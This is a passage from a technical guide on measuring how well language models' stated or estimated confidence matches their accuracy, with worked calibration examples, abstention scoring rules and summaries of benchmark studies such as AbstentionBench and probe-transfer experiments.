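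Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded competition mathematics problems in seven ways each and measured how often a model's answer changed, which is a behavioural sign of low confidence. Answers changed more often on problems that a larger share of other models failed (correlation 0.53 to 0.56), even among problems the model had answered correctly (0.42 to 0.55). Some of the model's apparent doubt therefore reflected how hard a problem was for other models, even when it could solve the problem itself.

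Their measure of difficulty is easy to reuse. For tested model $m$ and question $q$, it is the share of the other models in a group $M$ that answer wrongly:

$$D_{-m}(q)=\frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{m'\in M,\;m'\neq m}\mathbf{1}[m'\text{ is wrong on }q]$$

The tester groups questions by the share of other models that fail them, then compares the model's confidence in its correct and wrong answers within each group. Suppose four other models take the test, and one group contains the questions that two of them fail. If the tested model averages 70% confidence when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, the 20-point gap is evidence of something specific to that model. If both averages are 60%, its confidence in that group provides no evidence about its own knowledge.

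A second comparison is to calculate how well the other models' average confidence predicts the tested model's success. The other models should judge each question before seeing the tested model's answer. When Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B the answers from Llama3-70B, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

Both comparisons need questions that at least some of the models can answer, such as the older half of the pairs.

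### When a date is fair evidence

One objection to removing dates is that they are legitimate evidence of whether a model can know the answer. A model whose training data ends in January 2025 should report low confidence about the result of a vote in July 2025. This lower confidence helps users, and a test that removes every date does not measure the model's ability to provide it.

The objection is correct, and it is a reason to report results for both versions of each pair. Together they show how the model handles a possible gap in its knowledge with and without a date to signal it. Both matter in practice, since even in the test on two days of news, 83 of the 200 news questions had no time cue.

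A rule about dates still doesn't identify which obscure older facts a model is missing, and it can be wrong about recent ones. For example, it would have been a mistake to trust Qwen3-1.7B, the small model in Kazei's tests, less on science questions about events after its cutoff than on earlier ones. It answered 42% of the later questions correctly but only 29% of the earlier ones, apparently because later training had included some recent facts about technology companies.

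An undated question can also contain evidence about time. A model that has learned that Denys Shmyhal is the current prime minister can infer from "Who succeeded Denys Shmyhal?" that something has happened since its training. This inference depends on what the model learned, so it is closer to self-knowledge than a reaction to the digits "2025".

To use a date well, a model also needs some idea of where its knowledge ends. If GPT-OSS-120B relied on the cutoff it gives when asked, it would have low confidence in two years of news that it can partly recall. A tester can check for this awareness by asking two models with different measured cutoffs the same dated questions. If one model's knowledge ends in January 2024 and the other's in January 2025, only the first should lose confidence on events from mid-2024. If both lose confidence at the same date, they are probably reacting to the year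 itself.

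## Eliciting and scoring confidence

Once the questions are ready, the tester must get a confidence for every answer and score it. The same model can look cautious or overconfident depending on how the tester asks.

### Five ways to obtain confidence

| Method | What the tester does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | Token probabilities |
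| P(True) | Shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true and reads off the probability of "true" | Token probabilities |
| Stated percentage | Asks for a number from 0% to 100% | Text replies |
| Agreement | Asks the same question several times and counts matching answers | Text replies, at several times the cost |
| Abstention | Allows the model to reply "I don't know" | Text replies |

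Trained estimators need more, usually a set of marked answers and often the model's internal activations.

Token probabilities can mislead as a measure of confidence when an answer is longer than one token. Suppose a model guesses a name of five tokens. The first has a probability of 0.3, and the other four have 0.95 each because the first makes them easy to predict. The product is 0.24, and it would be lower for a longer name. Probability can also be split between wordings of the same answer, such as "CIA" and "Central Intelligence Agency". Some testers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.75 here, but this hides the low probability of the first token, which determines whom the model names.

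Many services don't supply these probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare them with stated confidence but could not get usable probabilities for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3. They also found that written reasoning distorts the probabilities. If a model has just written that the answer should be C, the probability of "C" in its final answer mostly reflects that sentence.

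P(True) avoids the problem of wording because the model judges the answer as a whole. But a model that doesn't know a fact also lacks the knowledge to check an answer about it, so it can still give a plausible wrong name a high score.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 methods on 11 models. The table shows average results for three of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

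| Method | ECE, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Stated percentage | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

All three methods had much worse calibration on PopQA than on SciQ, but they ranked answers at least as well. A tester who reported only one of these measures would reach opposite conclusions about the same confidence scores, depending on which one they chose.

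Stated percentages did worst of the three methods on PopQA, but stated confidence can also do best. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven methods on trivia that people had marked, and the confidence Llama-3.1-8B stated ranked its answers best, with an AUROC of 0.92. The best method depends on the model and the questions, so a tester with enough access should use at least two.

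### Why stated percentages run high

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Newer models still round. In a test by Michael and colleagues on life expectancy, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models. Rounding gives many answers the same confidence, so the AUROC can change noticeably if the software doesn't count ties as half.

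Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. In the life-expectancy test, the gap depended on difficulty. Given a person's sex and the age they had already reached, each model guessed the age at death and stated the chance that its guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from official US life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the average stated chance was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

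The models' confidence rose and fell with their accuracy, but by less, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A test made of recent news is about as hard as a factual test can be, so some overconfidence would appear even if the model had no special trouble with recent events. Comparing the results with those on obscure older questions, where accuracy is similarly low, separates the effect of difficulty from any effect of recency.

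### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement treats every repeated answer as a vote. If a tester samples $M$ answers $\hat{Y}_1,\dots,\hat{Y}_M$, the confidence in an answer $\tilde{Y}$ is the share that match it:

$$C=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i=\tilde{Y}]$$

If eight of ten sampled answers match, the confidence is 0.8. The method assumes that a model that doesn't know a fact will give a different answer each time, but it often repeats the same wrong one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors were at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones, and that four common ways of detecting errors all did poorly on them. One of the four, semantic entropy, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that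 varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated in all 15 samples.

Agreement among a model's answers to the same question can be most misleading in strong models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement of the tested models (0.89) on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the weakest correlation between agreement and correctness (0.20). When more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

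Questions about recent news are prone to this kind of error, because the old answer is often the obvious one. A model whose knowledge ends in 2024, if asked who was prime minister of Ukraine in August 2025, might name Denys Shmyhal 20 times out of 20, though Yulia Svyrydenko had taken office in July. The agreement among its answers would be 100%, and more samples would not change that. Letting the model reason first may make the problem worse, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found that reasoning makes wrong answers more consistent.

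Token probabilities can show some uncertainty that sampled answers do not. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement among sampled answers barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. A measure of how the model's last layer spread the remaining probability over other tokens had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, respectively.

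A tester who can see only text replies can ask for the model's three best guesses and the probability of each, which makes it consider alternatives. Another option in the framework of Xiong and colleagues is to suggest a wrong answer and see whether the model abandons its own. This tests how easily the model can be swayed as well as how much it knows, so it works better as a supplement than as the main measure.

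Abstention is the easiest confidence signal to collect but the crudest, because it doesn't distinguish a model that is 5% sure of its answer from one that is 45% sure. It also reflects what the developer trained the model to decline, as FinDendro's forced answers showed for GPT-5.

### Answer options, wording and ownership

A question's format can change calibration error more than the choice of model does. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, once as open questions and once as multiple choice, with the right answer alongside three wrong options written by GPT-4o-mini. The effect is large, though the models date from 2024.

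| Model | Accuracy, open | Accuracy, with options | ECE, open | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

Answer options made the questions easier, but there is little sign that they improved the models' judgement of what they knew. With options, GPT-4o seems to go from badly calibrated to almost perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy rose by 38 points while its confidence hardly changed. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 80% without options and 77% with them. The same calculation gives about 82% in both cases for GPT-4-turbo and small drops in confidence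 for the other two models. Open questions are therefore better for testing whether models know what they do not know, and a test with options should report the score expected from guessing.

Small changes to the instructions matter much less. Xia and colleagues varied the instruction in ten ways, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". When the model gave equivalent answers, the average standard deviation of its stated confidence was only one or two percentage points on SciQ and PopQA. The study did not reword the questions, so a tester should still reword a sample of them.

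The same study also sampled ten answers to each question and compared the model's confidence in answers with different meanings. Beyond the ordinary variation between equivalent answers, stated confidence differed by an average of only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. The differences were larger for P(True), at 0.18 and 0.25. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend mainly on the question and very little on the answer, so it is little help in choosing between a model's answers. This isn't always a fault, since two equally poor guesses deserve the same low confidence.

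Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that used each question's difficulty but not the answer, and it still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. They left agreement among samples out of the comparison because their own measures rely on several samples.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. For each MMLU question, they proposed all four options in turn.

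| Way of asking | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | Extra confidence in "own" answer, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. For the open models, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The scale in words somewhat exaggerates the excess, because the researchers counted "very high" as 100%.

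Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This improved calibration, but three quarters of the answers in their main test were wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have helped. They also found no clear difference in the effect between right and wrong answers, which suggests that the change corrects the overall level of confidence more than it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary format suits a tester who wants to know how a product behaves for its users, and one who wants the model's best estimate can try both.

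### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about events after its cutoff. It gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 5 are right, and 60 with a confidence of 0.2, of which 3 are right. Its accuracy is 8% and its average confidence is 48%. The calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=0.4\times|0.125-0.9|+0.6\times|0.05-0.2|=0.31+0.09=0.40$$

The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the 5 right and 35 wrong answers at 0.9, then those of the 3 right and 57 wrong answers at 0.2:

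$$\text{BS}=\frac{5(0.1)^2+35(0.9)^2+3(0.8)^2+57(0.2)^2}{100}=0.326$$

Pairing each of the 8 right answers with each of the 92 wrong ones gives 736 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5 × 57 = 285 of them. The two are tied in 5 × 35 + 3 × 57 = 346, and each tie counts as half a pair. The AUROC is therefore (285 + 173) / 736, or 0.62.

A program that gave every answer a confidence of 0.08 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.074, both far better than the model's. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because the eight right answers would have the same confidence as the wrong ones.

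The next example adds 100 questions about events from before the cutoff. The model answers each with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. The last column of the table shows a second program, which assigns confidence using only the date in the question: 0.9 for older events and 0.08 for recent ones.

| Measure | Recent | Older | Both pooled | Date-only program, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 90% | 49% | 49% |
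| Average confidence | 48% | 90% | 69% | 49% |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.326 | 0.090 | 0.208 | 0.082 |
| Brier skill score | −3.43 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The AUROC is 0.62 for the recent questions and 0.50 for the older ones, but it rises to 0.76 when the two groups are pooled. This happens because 83% of the pooled pairs compare a right answer about an older event with a wrong answer about a recent one, and the model usually ranks those pairs correctly just by being less confident about recent events in general. Pooling also makes the skill score positive, though it is zero in one group and far below zero in the other.

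The date-only program scores better than the model on every pooled measure of confidence, yet it cannot rank answers within either group. A pooled score can therefore be excellent even if the confidence ratings don't indicate which individual facts the model has. Testers should report the two groups separately and put the date-only program's score beside any pooled figure.

### Scoring a model that may abstain

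A tester needs at least two numbers to score a model that can abstain. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *error* here is the share of those answers that are wrong. With confidence scores, the tester can also calculate both for any threshold by accepting only the answers that score above it.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Recent, confidence 0.9 only | 40% | 87.5% |
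| Recent, all | 100% | 92% |
| Older, all | 100% | 10% |
| Pooled, confidence 0.9 only | 70% | 32% |
| Pooled, all | 100% | 51% |

In the pooled figures, dropping the low-confidence answers appears to cut the error from 51% to 32%. For recent events, dropping them removes 60% of the answers and barely reduces the error.

Most well-known tests report only accuracy, which encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes the effect on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, but scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

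In another test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered a question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This simple safeguard reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models but also removed some right ones, so using it would have hurt a model in a ranking by accuracy.

Their alternative is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one, where $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

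$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At a 50% chance, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should abstain. The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% instead of 75% if a tester copied it.

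In the worked example, a model that follows its stated confidence answers the 40 recent questions on which it stated 0.9 and abstains on the other 60. It earns 5 points and loses 105, for a total of −100. Declining every question would have scored zero. On the older questions it earns 90 and loses 30, for a total of 60. The penalty shows the effect of confident errors more clearly than an ECE of 0.40 does.

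Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the prompt, since a model can't account for the penalty for a wrong answer unless it is told what the penalty is. Without the rule, the score depends partly on how well the model's default threshold for answering matches the tester's choice of $t$. They also suggest asking each question at several thresholds. A model that answers at $t=0.5$ but abstains at $t=0.75$ has shown a confidence between 50% and 75% without stating a number.

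This works only if the model responds to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train models to follow stated thresholds did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. A tester should therefore check that coverage falls as the penalty rises. The run that requires an answer is the $t=0$ case, where a wrong answer has no penalty.

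### How many questions are enough

A test can have enough questions for one measure and far too few for another. In the worked example, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the recent answers is 40 points. With 100 independent questions, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 32 to 48 points, so the model is clearly overconfident. The interval for the AUROC of 0.62 runs from about 0.44 to 0.81. That includes 0.5, so the test can't show whether the model ranks its answers better than chance.

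The eight correct answers limit the precision of the AUROC, because every pair it compares must include one. To narrow the interval to 0.05 in either direction, the tester would need about 1,400 such questions, of which the model would answer about 110 correctly. Adding older questions doesn't help, since they belong to the other group. If the tester can't write 1,400 questions, it is better to report the gap and leave the question of ranking open.

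Like the estimates for KalshiBench, these figures assume independent questions, which several questions about one event are not. If each event supplies $m$ questions and the results within an event have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 400 questions from 100 events, four to an event, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 160. The true interval is then almost 1.6 times as wide as the usual formula suggests.

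A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can take this into account:

1. Draw events at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each event drawn, include all its questions, along with any rewordings and repeated samples.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

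Matched pairs of older and recent questions should stay together in each resample. To compare two models or two ways of asking, the tester scores both on the same resample and records the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared calibration errors this way over 1,000 resampling rounds, though they resampled questions rather than events.

### When the marker is wrong

Scoring confidence also requires judging whether each answer is right. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation, published between 2020 and 2026, and found that 61 left the marking to software. Only 14 of those checked the software against human judgement.

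To see how much this matters, the two researchers collected answers from four small models to 300 questions and had people mark them. They then scored seven confidence methods against the human marks and against those of automatic markers of varying quality, from exact word matching to GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the average change in AUROC for two cases, both with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Best method, by human marks | AUROC, human marks | Change with good markers | Change with medium markers | Change with bad markers |
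|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trivia | 0.92 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| P(True), ambiguous questions | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.37 |

Bad marking most distorted the results of the methods that worked best. In the second case, bad markers gave the truly best method an average rank of 6.4 out of seven. Results for poor methods changed less or even seemed to improve, because they contained little real information for the errors to destroy. The sample is small, at 100 answers per combination of model and question set, but the pattern was similar when the researchers resampled the questions.

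A marker's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how much its errors distorted the results, because the effect also depends on which answers it gets wrong. In the worked example, suppose the marker wrongly accepts 3 of the 92 wrong answers about recent events. If all three had a confidence of 0.9, the AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.68. If all three had a confidence of 0.2, it falls to 0.53. In both cases, recorded accuracy rises from 8% to 11%, and 3 of the 11 answers marked right are wrong.

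Answers about recent facts are especially hard for a language model to mark from memory, since it may not know the facts either. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models marking without a reference answer agree with experts mainly on questions the models could have answered themselves. The marker should therefore always have the answer key, but it should not see the stated confidence, which could influence its decision.

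Ilia and Aziz recommend testing the marker within the confidence evaluation. The tester has people mark a random sample of answers from each group, then compares the AUROC from their marks with the AUROC from the software's marks. For a few hundred short answers about recent news, having people mark every answer is simpler.

### What a report must disclose

Excluded answers deserve as much attention as scored ones. Michael and colleagues excluded replies they couldn't parse, including 54 in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". They kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut their set of 230 law-school admission questions to 86. Excluding hedges removes some of the replies in which a model came closest to admitting ignorance, so readers need the numbers to judge the effect.

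A report on a test of this kind should include:

- the exact model version, its stated and measured cutoffs, the safety margin and the dates of the test;
- the full prompts, including any date in the system prompt, and whether the model had search or other tools;
- the source of the questions, the generator if there was one, and the error rate found in an audit of the answer key;
- the method of obtaining confidence, the temperature and number of samples, and whether the answer appeared as the model's own;
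- the answer format, with the accuracy expected from guessing;
- the number of right, wrong, declined, unreadable and excluded answers in each group;
- accuracy, average confidence, ECE with its bins, Brier score and AUROC for older and recent questions separately;
- the scores of a constant confidence and of a program that uses only the date;
- the abstention rule, the threshold, and whether the model knew both;
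- who or what marked the answers, and how the scores change under human marking;
- the number of separate events, and intervals calculated by resampling those events;
- the individual questions, answers, confidences and marks, or the reason for withholding them.

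## Whether confidence measures carry over to unfamiliar questions

On unfamiliar questions, a model may fail to lower its confidence when it lacks a fact. A confidence estimator that works on one set of questions may also give misleading scores on another, as happened when Kadavath and colleagues moved theirs from trivia to LAMBADA.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* is the broadest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. Researchers at Meta combined 20 datasets and sorted their unanswerable questions into six kinds.

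| Kind | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Is humanity alone in the universe? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
| Stale | The answer changed after the model's training | Who is the prime minister of Ukraine? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal opinion | Is city life better than country life? |
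| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | A mathematics problem without its opening sentences |
| Underspecified intent | The question could mean several things | What is the drinking age? (no country given) |

Only the stale questions resemble a test built from recent news. A model can recognise the other kinds by reading carefully or applying facts it already has.

The researchers tested 20 models, none newer than early 2025. The models did well on questions whose answer nobody knows and did poorly on the other kinds. They almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Model size made little difference. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on an average of 66%, 64% and 68% of the unanswerable questions, respectively.

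A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. But the researchers also told it whether abstaining was the right response, which may have biased its classifications towards that response and inflated every tested model's score.

### Why stale facts are hard to label

For most of the stale questions, the researchers compared the versions of FreshQA from 28 October and 18 December 2024. The model should abstain if the stored answer had changed between those dates and answer otherwise.

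This rule mislabels some questions for models with early knowledge cutoffs. GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023. If an answer changed in mid-2024 and then stayed the same until December, the rule treats the question as answerable, although GPT-4o could only have learned the old answer. When the model sensibly abstains, the test counts this as a mistake.

The rule also depends on changes the model has no information about. France got a new prime minister in December 2024 and Germany kept its chancellor, so under the rule a model should abstain when asked who leads the French government and answer when asked who leads the German one. A model whose training data ends in 2023 has no basis for treating the two questions differently. It should be somewhat less confident in both answers, but a label of "answer" or "abstain" cannot reward that.

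Models that answered more FreshQA questions correctly tended to abstain less on the stale ones. A general willingness to answer could explain this, since it produces more correct answers as well as more outdated ones. The result was more encouraging in FinDendro, where GPT-5 claimed no knowledge of the controlled facts from after its measured cutoff. But FinDendro's questions about these facts named a date, while many of FreshQA's questions ask about the present.

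### The effect of reasoning training

KalshiBench did not settle whether reasoning makes models more overconfident. *AbstentionBench* has a better comparison, between two reasoning models and the ordinary models their developers built them from.

| Model | Average accuracy | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
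| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by three to five percentage points and cut abstention by 20 to 28 points. The average drop, reported as 24%, is also in percentage points. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy on mathematics and science, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Both models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway.

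The way the researchers ran the models may explain part of the drop. After s1.1 finished reasoning, they inserted the words "Final Answer:", which encourage the model to answer more than to admit it doesn't know.

Other models in the study did not show the same loss. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, as often as Llama 3.3 70B, and changing its reasoning effort had mixed effects. The study also tested the Tülu 3 models after successive stages of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, lowered abstention by only two points in the 8-billion-parameter model and one point in the 70-billion-parameter model. The large drops therefore show a problem with two reasoning models from early 2025, and other ways of training a model to reason may not cause it.

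### How often the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes newer figures from AA-Omniscience, its test of specialised facts. When the firm introduced the test in 2025, it had 6,000 questions, which a language model had written from academic and industry sources. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's missed questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If a model gives $W$ wrong answers and $C$ correct ones to $N$ questions, the rate is

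$$H=\frac{W}{N-C}$$

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon ran at a lower effort setting than Astra and Opus, which may account for some of the gap between them.

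A low rate can also come from abstaining too often, and a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guess wrongly on 20 of the other 40. The first answers all 60 correctly and abstains on the remaining 20, so its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The second also abstains on half of the questions it knows, which lowers its rate to 20 out of 70, or 29%, even though it makes just as many errors and gives half as many correct answers.

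The rates show that leading models differ greatly in how readily they guess. To find out whether Argon also recognises gaps in its own knowledge better than Astra, a tester would need to make both models answer the questions they declined. If Argon gets few of those right, its abstentions were justified.

### Teaching a model with a thousand graded answers

Whether a model abstains depends heavily on how its developer trained it. A trained confidence estimator avoids some of this dependence, but it has to work on questions unlike those in its training set.

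Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that confidence measures can carry over to unfamiliar questions. They trained models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was correct, using about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks. Their best version added *low-rank adapters*, small sets of trainable weights that adjust a network without changing its original weights. About 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as 20,000.

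The researchers also penalised the trained model for drifting far from the original model's predictions. Its average calibration error was 10.8% with the penalty and 29.9% without it. The AUROC hardly changed, at 71.6% and 70.2% respectively, so the penalty mainly corrected the level of confidence.

The estimator carried over to several kinds of new question. It did about as well on social science questions as on those from other subjects, although almost none were in its training set. It also carried over from multiple-choice questions to open ones, while a simpler probe that left the network unchanged did not. On SelfAware, it gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than an untrained method did.

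Kapoor and colleagues tested what the estimator had learned by replacing the model's answers in the training data with wrong options while keeping the original grades. The estimator could then learn only which questions the model tended to get right. It still did as well as the simple probe, but much worse than when trained on the model's actual answers. The original estimator's success therefore came partly from recognising hard questions and partly from judging the answers.

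### From trivia to harder questions

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested how well probes transfer between seven datasets. They defined confidence as the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. To measure the true value, they sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated the share that were correct, $\mu_i$. If $s_i$ is the estimated confidence, the score is

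$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\mu_i)^2$$

This is a Brier score that uses the success rate over many attempts instead of the outcome of one, so lower is still better.

The table compares some of the probes with the confidence the models stated when asked. MATH, like GSM8K, is a set of mathematics problems.

| Source of confidence | Tested on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
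| Probe trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | SimpleQA | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.089 |
| Probe trained on SimpleQA | SimpleQA | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Probe trained on SimpleQA | TriviaQA | 0.334 | 0.426 | 0.569 |
| Probe trained on GSM8K | MATH | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| Probe trained on GSM8K | SimpleQA | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.863 |
| Model's stated confidence | SimpleQA | 0.274 | 0.467 | 0.189 |

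The move from TriviaQA to SimpleQA is the closest to a test on recent news, because the models could answer very few of the new questions. They got 49% to 65% right on TriviaQA but only 2% to 4% on SimpleQA. The trivia probes' average confidence also fell. On TriviaQA, it was within about three points of each model's accuracy. On SimpleQA, it was at most 22% for Olmo, 27% for Qwen and 34% for GPT-OSS. These limits follow from the probes' scores, because the average gap between confidence and success rate cannot be larger than the square root of the score. The probes were also far more accurate than the models' own stated confidence.

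But the trivia probes' confidence was still too high. A program that always gave 0% confidence would beat all three, because lower scores are better and it would score no more than each model's average accuracy (0.019, 0.031 and 0.039). Probes trained on SimpleQA itself scored lower, having learned that its questions were generally hard, but they could barely tell which few the models could answer. The correlation between their ranking of the questions and the true one was 0.16 for Olmo and GPT-OSS and 0.03 for Qwen.

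In the other direction, probes trained on SimpleQA did worse on TriviaQA than random confidence, which scored between 0.26 and 0.29. Their training data contained almost only failures, so they probably learned to give low confidence to everything. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even between sets of factual questions if their difficulty differs enough.

The mathematics probes made the opposite error. GSM8K is easy for these models, and the probe trained on it for GPT-OSS scored 0.863 on SimpleQA, which corresponds to a typical error of 93 percentage points. It predicted that the model would almost certainly answer correctly on questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

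Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, particularly mathematics, but not consistently across domains. Adding trivia to the mathematics training data prevented the worst failure. A probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K scored between 0.040 and 0.071 on SimpleQA. The training set for a test on news should therefore include factual questions, with enough right and wrong answers for the probe to learn from both.

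### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, studied the use of confidence scores to decide which answers to accept without human review. They trained a simple classifier on the last layer of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. More than 99% of the classifier's training answers came from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. They then applied the classifier, unchanged, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including biomedical and school textbook questions.

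| Measure | Original datasets | Six outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier's AUROC | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of answers scored above 0.5 | 95% | 88% |
| Correct answers scored above 0.5 | 76% | 63% |
| Answers accepted at 95% accuracy | 62.1% | 20.7% |

The AUROC fell only slightly, but the share of answers that a user could accept at 95% accuracy fell by two thirds, to 20.7%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the new threshold using the same answers on which they tested it. With any other method they compared, a user could accept at most 0.4% of answers.

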